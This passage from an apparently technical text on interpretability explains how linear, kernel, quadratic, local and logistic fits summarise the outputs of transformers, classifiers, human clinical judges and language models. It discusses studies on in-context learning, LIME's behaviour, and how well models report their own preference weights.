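to the model's outputs by least squares. With φⱼ(x) = xⱼ, this is the linear fit. Other choices allow the summary to bend, but it stays linear in the coefficients, so the formulas for the weights, their standard errors and R-squared still hold with φ(x) in place of x.

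### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel,

$$K(x, x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2v^2}\Big),$$

equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth v. Kernel ridge regression places one such bump on each example in the context and adds them up:

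$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, K(x_i, x), \qquad (K + \lambda I)\, w = y .$$

In the second equation, K is the n × n matrix of similarities among the example inputs, and λ sets how strongly functions that vary sharply are penalised. The best λ depends on the noise, as in ordinary ridge regression. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. If the labels are the sum of such a function's values, with covariance K, and normal noise with variance σ², then λ = σ² gives the smallest expected squared error.

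For example, take a single input, v = 1 and λ = 1, with label 1 at x = 0 and label 3 at x = 1. The coefficients are 0.05 and 1.48, and the predictions at the two examples are 0.95 and 1.52. Rearranging the equation for w explains these coefficients:

$$\lambda w_i = y_i - f(x_i).$$

Each coefficient is the difference between that example's label and the predictor's output, divided by λ. The first example gets almost no weight because the bump on the second example nearly reaches the first example's label. Each coefficient belongs to an example in the context rather than to an input such as floor area, so kernel weights can help identify an algorithm but do not show how much weight a model gives each input.

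### Transformers trained on random curves

Yan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on labels from Gaussian processes with five input dimensions, v = 1, up to 40 examples, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A linear summary would describe such functions poorly. In one experiment, where the inputs are normal with a standard deviation of 0.6, the best linear function accounts for only about 36 per cent of the target functions' variance on average.

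They computed the kernel between each of the 200 test inputs described earlier and every example. They then fitted one coefficient per example to the transformer's outputs, using the same small ridge penalty as before, and took the cosine between these coefficients and the ones from exact kernel ridge regression. To follow the computation through the network, they trained a linear readout for each layer, as Fu and colleagues had done for linear regression.

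With 40 examples, SimW rose with depth on all three input distributions. Longer contexts generally needed more layers to reach the same similarity. The prediction error also approached that of kernel ridge regression, and did so in earlier layers when the context was short.

Yan and colleagues ran the random-parameter control mentioned earlier both with the trained network's readouts and with newly trained ones. The result was near zero in both cases, so the readouts alone do not create the similarity. Using the trained network's own output layer in place of the readouts made the errors at intermediate layers noisier but left the rise in SimW about the same.

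Forty adjustable bumps can approximate many smooth functions, so a good match might be weak evidence about the kernel. To test this, Yan and colleagues kept the transformer and its data but switched to the arc-cosine kernel in both the fit and the exact solution. SimW was much lower, rising in the early layers and declining in the later ones, while the similarity under the Gaussian kernel kept rising. The later layers therefore approach the solution for the kernel that generated the data, rather than just any smooth curve through the examples.

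Yan and colleagues also varied the noise in the test contexts while holding λ at the noise variance from training. In late layers, the transformer's error was generally close to that of kernel ridge regression, but somewhat higher on cleaner labels and lower on noisier ones. They suggest that the network resembles an iterative method stopped early. Stopping early smooths the predictions more than λ alone does, which increases error when the labels are clean and reduces it when they are noisy.

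It is harder to tell which iterative method the layers might be using. Each layer was compared with five solvers: gradient descent, an accelerated version of it, conjugate gradient, and two versions of Richardson iteration, which repeatedly adds a fraction of the remaining error y − (K + λI)w to the coefficients w. The late layers matched all five about equally well, because all five converge to the same coefficients.

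Yan and colleagues proved that a transformer can approximately run one of the Richardson versions, in which each example's error is divided by the sum of its row in K. Standard attention scales its weights to sum to one, so with suitable parameters it produces the kernel matrix with each row already divided by its sum. The proof does not show that the trained networks run this version. The speed of convergence does not indicate whether they do, because the two Richardson versions needed similar numbers of iterations.

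### When different coefficients give the same predictions

Kernel coefficients can differ widely between predictors that give nearly the same outputs. Suppose two examples lie at x = 0 and x = 0.01, with v = 1. The coefficients (1, 1) and (11, −9) have a cosine of only 0.10, yet the predictors' outputs never differ by more than about 0.06. This is because the kernels centred on the two examples almost coincide, so only the sum of their coefficients matters much. A low SimW between two kernel fits is therefore weak evidence that the predictors behave differently.

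SPD avoids the problem because it compares predictions directly and does not depend on the functions chosen for the fit. Kernel functions overlap and are correlated with one another, so with them SPD and the distance between coefficients can disagree even on standard normal inputs.

### Squares and products of the inputs

A quadratic fit adds the square of each input and the product of each pair of inputs. This repairs several of the failures described earlier. It reproduces x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ exactly. In the example where the linear fit to x₁² gave a weight of 2/3 to an unused input x₂, the quadratic fit puts all the weight on x₁². For max(0, x) on standard normal inputs, the best quadratic is roughly 0.20 + 0.50x + 0.20x², and R-squared rises from 0.73 to 0.97.

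A quadratic can still miss the curvature. For x³ on standard normal inputs, adding x² to the linear fit leaves R-squared at 0.60. Adding x³ raises it to 1, but the coefficient on x falls from 3 to 0, so a coefficient's meaning depends on which other functions are in the fit. Polynomials also extrapolate badly. At x = −6, the quadratic fitted to max(0, x) gives 4.4 instead of 0.

The number of coefficients in a quadratic grows with the square of the number of inputs. Including the intercept, a quadratic has 45 coefficients for 8 inputs and 231 for 20, so 200 test inputs are too few to determine it in 20 dimensions.

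With access to a network's parameters, one can sometimes avoid queries altogether. Belrose and Rigg derive the best linear and quadratic approximations for networks with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = W_2\, \phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are parameters and φ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit. Let z = W₁x + b₁. If x is normal, each zᵢ is normal too, and Stein's lemma gives

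$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(x, \phi(z_i)\big) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, z_i)\; E[\phi'(z_i)] .$$

Since Cov(x, z) = Cov(x)W₁ᵀ, the inverse of Cov(x) in the projection formula cancels, which leaves the matrix of slopes

$$B = W_2\, D\, W_1, \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}\big(E[\phi'(z_1)],\, E[\phi'(z_2)],\, \dots\big).$$

The best linear approximation thus replaces each hidden unit's nonlinear function with its average slope. For φ(z) = max(0, z), the average slope is the probability that z is positive, which is why a single such unit had a slope of 0.84 on inputs from N(1, 1).

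### A network that becomes less linear during training

Belrose and Rigg applied the method to a small network that classifies handwritten MNIST digits. They modelled the images as a mixture of normal distributions, one per digit, and saved the network at many points during training. The variance that the linear approximation left unexplained began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000. The variance that the quadratic approximation left unexplained hardly changed over the same period. At the end of training, the quadratic still accounted for over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs.

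This suggests that the network first learns a nearly linear function and then adds mostly quadratic terms. The evidence from the first few hundred steps is less clear. Unexplained variance fell for both approximations, as if the network were becoming simpler, but it did not fall when Belrose and Rigg compared the predicted class probabilities instead.

The quadratic required a lot of computation even for these small images. A 28 × 28 image has 784 inputs and 307,720 squares and products, and the exact solution for the mixture requires a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries. For standard normal inputs that matrix is diagonal, so the solution is easy to compute. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the coefficients for standard normal inputs and adjusted them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

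The linear approximation can help identify which directions in the images matter to the network. The network has one output per digit, so the approximation's coefficient matrix B has ten rows, and its singular value decomposition gives ten directions, ordered by their effect on the linear approximation. Removing the first four from every test image cut the network's accuracy below 50 per cent. Removing all ten reduced it to near chance, although people could still read the digits.

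The linear approximation had to fail once all ten directions were removed, because its output then no longer depended on the image. The network could have kept working, so its failure is good evidence that it depends on those directions. This is stronger evidence than a high R-squared, which shows only that the two outputs vary together. Part of the network's failure could still come from the edited images being unlike the training data. Removing ten other directions with the same variance would help separate the two explanations.

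Some of the feedforward layers, or MLPs, in transformers hardly need a richer approximation than a linear one. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) fitted linear functions to these layers in several language models, then replaced one layer at a time with its linear fit and measured the increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In Pythia-2.8B, perplexity rose by 1.9 per cent for the least affected layer and 513 per cent for the first layer. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised it by more than 3.7 per cent. How well a linear function approximates a layer therefore varies between models as well as between layers.

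### Slopes around a single input

One can also keep the linear function and use it only near one input. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is the best-known method of this kind. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed minimising a weighted sum of squares,

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\, \big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

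where x is the input of interest, z runs over altered versions of it, g is the linear function, and D is a measure of distance. The width σ determines how quickly the weights fall off. For text, g does not use the model's own inputs but a list of ones and zeros that records which words the altered document keeps. LIME also limits the number of non-zero coefficients so that people can read the result.

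Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave large weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input x.

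*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler version of LIME, which draws test inputs from a normal distribution centred at x and fits a linear function to the predictor's outputs, weighting all samples equally. With many samples, the coefficients approach those of the projection formula, so they are implicit linear weights for test inputs concentrated around x. By Stein's lemma, they also equal the predictor's average gradient over that distribution.

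The width of the test input distribution can change even the sign of the fitted slope. One example is fitting a line to f(x) = −x + sin(5x), a falling line with a ripple, using normally distributed test inputs centred at zero.

| Standard deviation of the test inputs | Fitted slope at zero |
|---|---|
| 0 (the gradient) | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.41 |
| 0.2 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 | −0.78 |
| 1 | −1.00 |

The local slope follows the ripple in a narrow neighbourhood and the trend in a wide one. Both slopes are correct for their own test inputs, so a local slope is hard to interpret without knowing the width of the neighbourhood.

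Agarwal and colleagues also derived a theoretical bound on how many queries the fit needs. The bound grows when the width is very small or very large, but in their experiments smaller widths converged faster. This makes sense for a smooth, deterministic model, because the residual shrinks with the square of the width and the error in the slope is roughly the residual divided by the width. If the model samples its outputs, the noise does not shrink with the width, so narrow neighbourhoods need more queries.

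### LIME's default settings for tables

The standard LIME software behaves quite differently on tables. It divides each column into four bins with equal shares of the data, and replaces each value by 1 if it falls in the same bin as x and 0 otherwise. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out the coefficients that this procedure approaches with many samples. A sample that differs from x in k bins gets weight

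$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{k}{2\nu^2}\Big),$$

where ν is the width. The default is ν² = 0.75d for d columns. Even a sample that differs from x in every column therefore keeps a weight of exp(−2/3) ≈ 0.51. Since the samples also come from all the bins with equal probability, the default explanation is hardly local.

For a very wide neighbourhood, the coefficient on a column becomes 4/3 times the difference between the model's average output in x's bin and its average over all bins. If predicted prices rise steadily with floor area, LIME gives floor area a positive coefficient for a house in the largest quarter and a negative one for a house in the smallest quarter, even though an extra square metre adds the same amount to both predicted prices. The coefficient describes the effect of being in that bin and should not be read as a slope.

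As ν shrinks to zero, all the coefficients shrink to zero, because only samples in the same bins as x count and these all have the same ones and zeros. At intermediate widths, a coefficient can change sign, as Garreau and von Luxburg observed for a model trained on wine data. They recommend large widths to keep the coefficients from vanishing or behaving erratically.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) had earlier reported a related problem with a linear model. For f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, a version of LIME with slightly different weights gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at width ν = 1. At ν = 0.53, the second coefficient was zero. An ordinary linear fit would return 10 and −10 at any width, so the error comes from LIME's bins rather than from restricting the fit to a neighbourhood.

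### Input gradients

The local slope of a smooth model approaches its gradient as the width of a normal neighbourhood shrinks to zero. Software can usually compute the gradient in one extra pass through the network. Without access to the network's internals, one can approximate the gradient with d + 1 queries by changing each input slightly in turn.

von Oswald and colleagues compared gradients in their tests of whether attention performs gradient descent. They trained a single simplified attention layer on problems with 10 input dimensions and 10 examples. The layer's prediction is linear in the query, and over 10,000 new problems its gradients agreed almost perfectly with those from one step of gradient descent with a tuned step size.

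They cautioned that the underlying algorithms could still differ, and also checked the parameters. After correcting for scale, they averaged the trained parameters with those they had constructed to perform gradient descent, and the averaged layer predicted as well as either. With five layers, the gradients again matched almost perfectly, this time with those of GD++, a variant of gradient descent. But averaging the parameters made the predictions worse, so the evidence about the mechanism was weaker.

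In a further experiment, they added a feedforward layer and trained the network to fit sine waves. The output was no longer linear in the query, so they noted that the prediction and gradient capture only the first two terms of a Taylor expansion around the query. Two functions can match in both at one point and still differ elsewhere. For example, x² and −x² have the same value and slope at x = 0 but curve in opposite directions. Comparing predictions at many queries can reveal such differences.

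Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat LIME, the gradient and six other methods as linear approximations that differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and how they measure error. They prove that no explanation is best everywhere. However well a linear function fits a nonlinear model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its maximum error is at least as large as the lowest maximum error any linear function could achieve over the whole domain. They also note that LIME software does not normally test its fit on new samples, which makes it easy to overfit when there are few samples.

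### Choosing what to fit

The table compares the options for a model with 8 inputs and a context of 40 examples. The linear, quadratic and local fits include an intercept.

| Fitted function | Coefficients | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9 | Queries | Misses all curvature |
| Gaussian kernel | 40 | Queries, the example inputs and a bandwidth | Similar examples have poorly determined coefficients |
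| Quadratic | 45 | Queries, or the parameters of a suitable network | Grows quickly with the number of inputs and extrapolates badly |
| Local linear | 9 per location | Queries near each location, or gradients | Depends on the width and holds only nearby |

Extra coefficients make the fit less precise unless they remove enough of the residual. With p coefficients, T test inputs and residual variance s², sampling adds roughly s²p/T to the squared prediction error. For the random functions that Yan and colleagues used, with normal inputs, a quadratic raises the average share of variance explained from 36 to 63 per cent. This divides s² by about 1.7, but the number of coefficients rises from 6 to 21, so the sampling error doubles. With 200 test inputs, the quadratic still fits much better overall.

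R-squared on new test inputs reflects both effects, so it is a fair way to compare families. It should not be the only criterion, because the best-fitting family may not answer the question. Testing whether a transformer performs kernel ridge regression requires that method's kernel. A local slope is more useful for estimating the value of an extra square metre in a particular house, and it should be fitted over a neighbourhood that covers the changes in floor area the owner has in mind.

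## Applying the fit to language models and human judges

Psychologists were fitting linear functions to people's judgements decades before anyone fitted them to transformers. A clinician rates many patients from a set of cues, such as test scores. A researcher then regresses the ratings on the cues and reads the coefficients as the clinician's "policy". Unlike the small transformers of the earlier sections, people may rate the same case differently on another day, and a researcher can ask them which weights they think they use. Both are also true of language models, so the older work is a good guide to the problems language models raise.

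### Paramorphic models of clinicians

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues per person, and again several days later. The linear function that best fit each judge's ratings correlated with them at 0.948 for one judge and 0.829 for the other.

The first judge's repeat ratings correlated with the original ratings at 0.876, and the second judge's at 0.836. If the noise in each judge's two sets of ratings is independent, no function of the cues should correlate with a single set at more than the square root of these values, or 0.94 and 0.91. The first judge was therefore as linear as the data could show. For the second judge, the linear function's correlation of 0.829 is 0.907 of the maximum (0.829/0.914), so it accounts for 82 per cent (0.907²) of the consistent variance. The other 18 per cent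 may be nonlinear.

Hoffman called the function fitted to the first judge "paramorphic", and did not conclude that the judge was adding up weighted scores. The term comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so a chemist who knows only the formula cannot tell them apart. Similarly, x + y and √(x² + 2xy + y²) are equal whenever x + y is positive, so judgements on those cases cannot show which one a judge computes. When gradient descent and Newton's method reach the same weights, the weights alone cannot show which method was used.

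Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance. The less linear judge's points agreed closely with the fitted weights. The more linear judge's points differed noticeably from the fitted weights on three of the nine cues, which shows that a person can follow a linear rule very consistently and still describe it badly.

In another case, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He described a rule in which extreme scores counted most and some scores mattered only in pairs. Hoffman built a model with these features, including two products of scores, and its ratings correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's. A plain linear function reached 0.91. The psychologist had also overrated the importance of both products. This is only one person, and Hoffman offers the case as an illustration.

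Hoffman's preferred measure of importance is less convincing. He replaced each standardised coefficient β with a "relative weight",

$$\frac{\beta_i\, r_i}{R^2},$$

where rᵢ is the correlation between cue i and the judgements. These weights sum to one, and a cue that has no correlation with the judgements gets zero. In his example, two cues correlate at 0.707 with each other and at 0.4 and 0 with the judgements. The coefficients are 0.80 and −0.57, but the relative weights are 1 and 0. Hoffman considers this an improvement. Yet a judge who really does subtract the second cue could produce exactly these correlations, and would lower the rating if that cue alone went up. The coefficient describes this response correctly, and the relative weight hides it.

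### When the model beats the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a linear model of a judge could predict the truth better than the judge. He used data in which 29 clinical psychologists rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear function of these scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

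The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's at 0.31. The model did better than the psychologist it was fitted to in 25 of 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

An equation from earlier work on judgement explains how an imitation can outperform the original. Scale the ratings and the diagnoses to variance 1, and split each into its best linear fit on the cues plus a residual. Neither residual correlates with any cue, so the cross terms vanish and the judge's accuracy is

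$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and their linear fit, R_e is the same for the diagnoses, G is the correlation between the two linear fits, and C is the correlation between the two residuals. The linear model has no residual, so its accuracy is simply

$$r_{\text{model}} = G R_e .$$

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with the model raises accuracy by about 0.07 because it removes the factor R_s, and lowers it by about 0.05 because it discards any valid information in the residual.

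Goldberg attributes the gain to the removal of noise caused by boredom, fatigue and distraction. One of his results supports this, because the linear model gave no gain when averaging had already removed most of the noise. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a linear model of that average correlated at 0.33. But the residuals were not pure noise. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed the same ratings and found that models that also use the spread of scores within a patient's profile fit them better than the linear model does.

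A deterministic network has no noise for a linear fit to remove, so the fit can predict more accurately than the network only if the network's nonlinearity reduces accuracy overall. In Eshbaugh's insurance data, the nonlinearity improved accuracy.

### Why many weightings predict almost equally well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested whether these models succeed because their fitted weights capture a judge's expertise. He compared the fitted weights with random ones. He and Bernard Corrigan chose only the sign of each random weight by hand, so that every cue counted in a sensible direction, and drew its size from a normal distribution. They built 10,000 such models for each of five prediction problems. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and true outcomes.

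| Problem | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

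Random weights did better than the models of the judges in three of the five problems, and equal weights did better in all five. Dawes (1972) had already argued that random linear models outperform real judges, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. Much of the success of the judges' models therefore comes from their being linear and having the right signs, and little comes from the exact sizes of the weights.

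This is because moderate changes in the weights hardly change the predictions, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". If x and y have equal variance and no correlation, x + 2y and 2x + y correlate at 0.80, although they reverse the importance of the two cues. If x and y correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.93.

For uncorrelated cues with equal variance, the correlation between two linear predictors equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. With 11 cues, two random weight vectors that share only their signs have an average cosine of about 0.67. This gives another baseline for weight similarity, since a value near 0.67 would show that a model and a candidate agree only on the signs of their weights.

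The scaling of the cues can also determine whether a linear model beats the judge. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 loan officers predicted bankruptcies from five financial ratios, and 77 per cent of them did better than their own linear models. Several of the ratios had highly skewed distributions. When Goldberg transformed these to be closer to normal and refitted the models, 72 per cent of the models did better than the officers.

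### Language models told to predict linearly

The same fit can be applied to a language model instead of a clinician. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked language models to state weights for medical prediction tasks, giving a mean and a standard deviation for each input. They wanted to use these as priors, which are probability distributions over a linear model's weights before it sees any data. They also checked whether one of the language models, GPT-3.5-turbo, used similar weights when it made predictions itself.

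To obtain the weights behind GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions, they told the model to act as a linear predictor and queried it on 25 inputs, with every coordinate drawn uniformly from −5 to 5. They did this five times for each of 100 wordings of the task and fitted a linear function each time. For diagnoses, the model gave a probability p, and they fitted the function to log(p/(1 − p)), which, unlike p, can take any value. The 500 fitted weight vectors form a distribution that can be compared with the stated one.

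With no labelled patients in the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers on the medical tasks were close to linear. With 25, they stayed fairly close to linear for diabetes and heart disease, but the errors of the linear fit became large for breast cancer and hypothyroidism.

Capstick and colleagues measured these errors on the same 25 queries they used for fitting. Each fit for the diabetes and heart disease tasks has 11 coefficients, one for each of the 10 inputs plus an intercept. If the residuals behave like noise, the measured squared error is 14/25, or 56 per cent, of its true size. The breast cancer task has 30 inputs, and a function with 31 coefficients can match any 25 outputs exactly, so a small error there is no evidence that the model was linear. The large error after the examples must also have some cause other than nonlinearity in the model, perhaps a numerical problem in the fit.

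Capstick and colleagues compared the stated and fitted weights with the energy statistic. For vectors X and X′ drawn from one distribution and Y and Y′ from the other, it is

$$H = \frac{2E\lVert X-Y\rVert - E\lVert X-X'\rVert - E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert}{2E\lVert X-Y\rVert},$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and at most 1. The values ranged from 0.15 for hypothyroidism to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. For comparison, two normal distributions of a single variable with equal spread give 0.15 if their means are about 0.85 standard deviations apart, and 0.39 if they are about 1.7 apart. The fitted weights often centred near zero, while the stated ones expressed definite views about which inputs matter. Some of the difference may be sampling error, since each fitted vector rests on so few queries.

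The clearest mismatch came from an artificial task in which the prompt gave the formula y = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃. GPT-3.5-turbo returned narrow distributions around the correct weights when asked for them, but it made large errors when asked for predictions and tended to avoid negative answers.

They also tested whether the model learned from examples according to Bayes' rule, which says how a prior should change given new data. They took the weights fitted before the examples as the prior, calculated how the data from the 25 patients should change them, and compared the result with the weights fitted after the model saw those patients. They concluded that GPT-3.5-turbo followed Bayes' rule for diabetes but not for heart disease. The energy statistics were 0.02 and 0.04, equivalent to gaps of only about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations in the one-variable comparison, so the contrast depends heavily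 on how the plots look.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so its trouble with a three-term formula is weak evidence about current models. Capstick and colleagues also obtained stated priors from newer models, including GPT-4-turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1, but fitted weights only to GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions.

### Which curves a language model expects

Newer models do much better at numerical prediction from examples. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 examples of a random function of one to four inputs, drawn from a Gaussian process. With enough examples, the models' errors often came close to those of Gaussian process regression with the correct kernel, and were well below those expected from copying the nearest example's label.

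They then asked which kernel best explains the predictions. Unlike the kernel fits of Yan and colleagues, their method needs only one prediction per context. For each candidate kernel, they computed the mean μ and variance σ² that a Gaussian process would assign to the next label, and then the log-likelihood of the language model's prediction ŷ:

$$\log p(\hat y) = -\tfrac12 \log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(\hat y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

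All three models' predictions were most likely under the Matérn 1/2 kernel, which produces jagged functions, and least likely under the squared exponential (Gaussian) kernel, which produces smooth ones. This held even when the examples came from smooth functions.

However, the comparison is biased towards jagged kernels, because they usually predict with a larger variance and so penalise an answer far from their prediction less. Suppose both kernels predict 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the smooth one and 0.3 for the jagged one. An answer of 0.3 then has a probability density of 0.04 under the smooth kernel and 0.81 under the jagged one. Akata and colleagues found the same bias when they scored a Gaussian process that actually used the smooth kernel. After a correction for the larger variance, some of the language models' predictions became more likely under smoother kernels.

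The evidence is stronger on length scale, the distance over which a function's values stay similar. Even after the correction, the predictions were more likely under squared exponential kernels with short length scales. Further training on smooth functions made the predictions more likely under the smooth kernel, so this tendency is not fixed.

### From ratings to choices

Many decisions are choices between two options, and a choice gives the researcher a 0 or a 1 instead of a number. The usual replacement for least squares is logistic regression, which ProPublica used on the COMPAS scores. Let d be the vector of differences between options A and B on each attribute, such as price or floor area, and p the probability of choosing A. The model is

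$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot d ,$$

and the fit picks the β₀ and β that make the observed choices most probable. A weight of 0.7 means that one extra unit of the attribute roughly doubles the odds of choosing A. The intercept β₀ measures any preference for option A that has nothing to do with its attributes, for example because it comes first in the prompt.

Least squares on the zeros and ones can still be useful. If p depends on d only through w·d, and d is normally distributed, the fitted slopes are proportional to w by Stein's lemma. Logistic regression does not need normally distributed inputs if the logistic formula for p is correct, and it keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

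Choices give less information about the size of the weights than ratings do. Suppose a chooser computes w·d, adds random noise from a logistic distribution with scale s, and picks A if the total is positive. The fit then returns β = w/s. Doubling both the weights and the noise leaves β unchanged, so a larger β may only mean more consistent choices. With no noise, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows, and the fit has no finite solution unless a prior or penalty limits β. This can easily happen with a language model that always gives its most probable answer.

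Ratios of weights do not depend on s. If one attribute is a price, dividing another attribute's weight by the weight on price and reversing the sign gives the amount of money that would offset a one-unit change in that attribute. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated such amounts from language models' choices between hotel rooms. The estimates for a harbour view and a better floor were generally lower for GPT-4o, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Llama 3.3 70B than for human participants in an earlier study.

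### Fitted weights and reported weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, repeated Hoffman's comparison of fitted and stated weights with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They first trained the models on random preferences, so that the models could not answer from common sense. They invented 100 tasks, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and drew five weights between −100 and 100 for each. They then trained the models on 50 choices per task that followed these weights, without revealing the weights themselves.

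After training, each model made 50 new choices per character, and a logistic regression recovered the weights it was using. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models were also asked to report their weights, in separate conversations so that they could not look back at their choices. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the original models, which had not been trained on the preferences, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01.

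A second round of training, on correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never trained on, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The results for the new characters are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because ordinary ideas about who likes what could shape both the choices and the reports. Plunkett and colleagues give 0.80 as the highest correlation observed in people.

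Errors in the fitted weights lower all these correlations. Each set of five weights for the trained characters was fitted to 50 choices. If a second set of 50 choices gave weights that correlated at 0.8 with the first, even a model with perfect self-knowledge would be expected to score only about 0.89. Repeating the fit on new choices would allow the same correction that Hoffman made for his judges.

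Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ran the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, this time without training them on reports. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, and their fitted weights correlated at about 0.9 with the intended weights, but only the largest model came to report its new weights accurately. Early in one of its training runs, the fitted weights already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, while the reports correlated at only 0.25 with the fitted weights. Later in the run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the final reports correlated negatively with behaviour.

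They also looked for the cause inside the network. In 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, they measured how much each added parameter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports use some of the same stored information as the choices, which the fitted weights alone could not have shown.

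Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied preferences that nobody had trained into the models. They gave GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B pairs of options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In one theme the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would take them. They showed each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first option would not distort the weights. They then fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 responses for each theme and model setting.

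The fitted weights predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new pairs. Freedman and Toni also asked the models which attribute mattered most, and compared the answer with the attribute that most favoured the predicted choice, measured by multiplying each attribute's weight by the difference between the two options on it. The two matched 61 per cent of the time, ranging from 37 per cent for GPT-5-nano on software to 85 per cent for GPT-5-mini on public policy.

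Some of this disagreement comes from the fit rather than the models' reports. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its main attribute favours an option the model rejected, so a model that names a reason for its actual choice is counted as mistaken. If models always name such a reason, they agree with the regression in about 76 per cent (0.61/0.804) of the cases where it predicts their choice correctly. Near-ties between attributes would explain some of the remaining mismatches. When one of the four attributes was irrelevant (the symmetry of a drug's packaging), the models named it in only 0.3 per cent of answers.

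Weights are harder to estimate for individual people, because nobody can ask a person for thousands of choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated how much weight individuals put on features of AI responses, such as length, from the responses they preferred. People differed in stable ways, but their personal weights were poorly reproducible when estimated from few choices, and using them only slightly improved predictions of a person's preferences.
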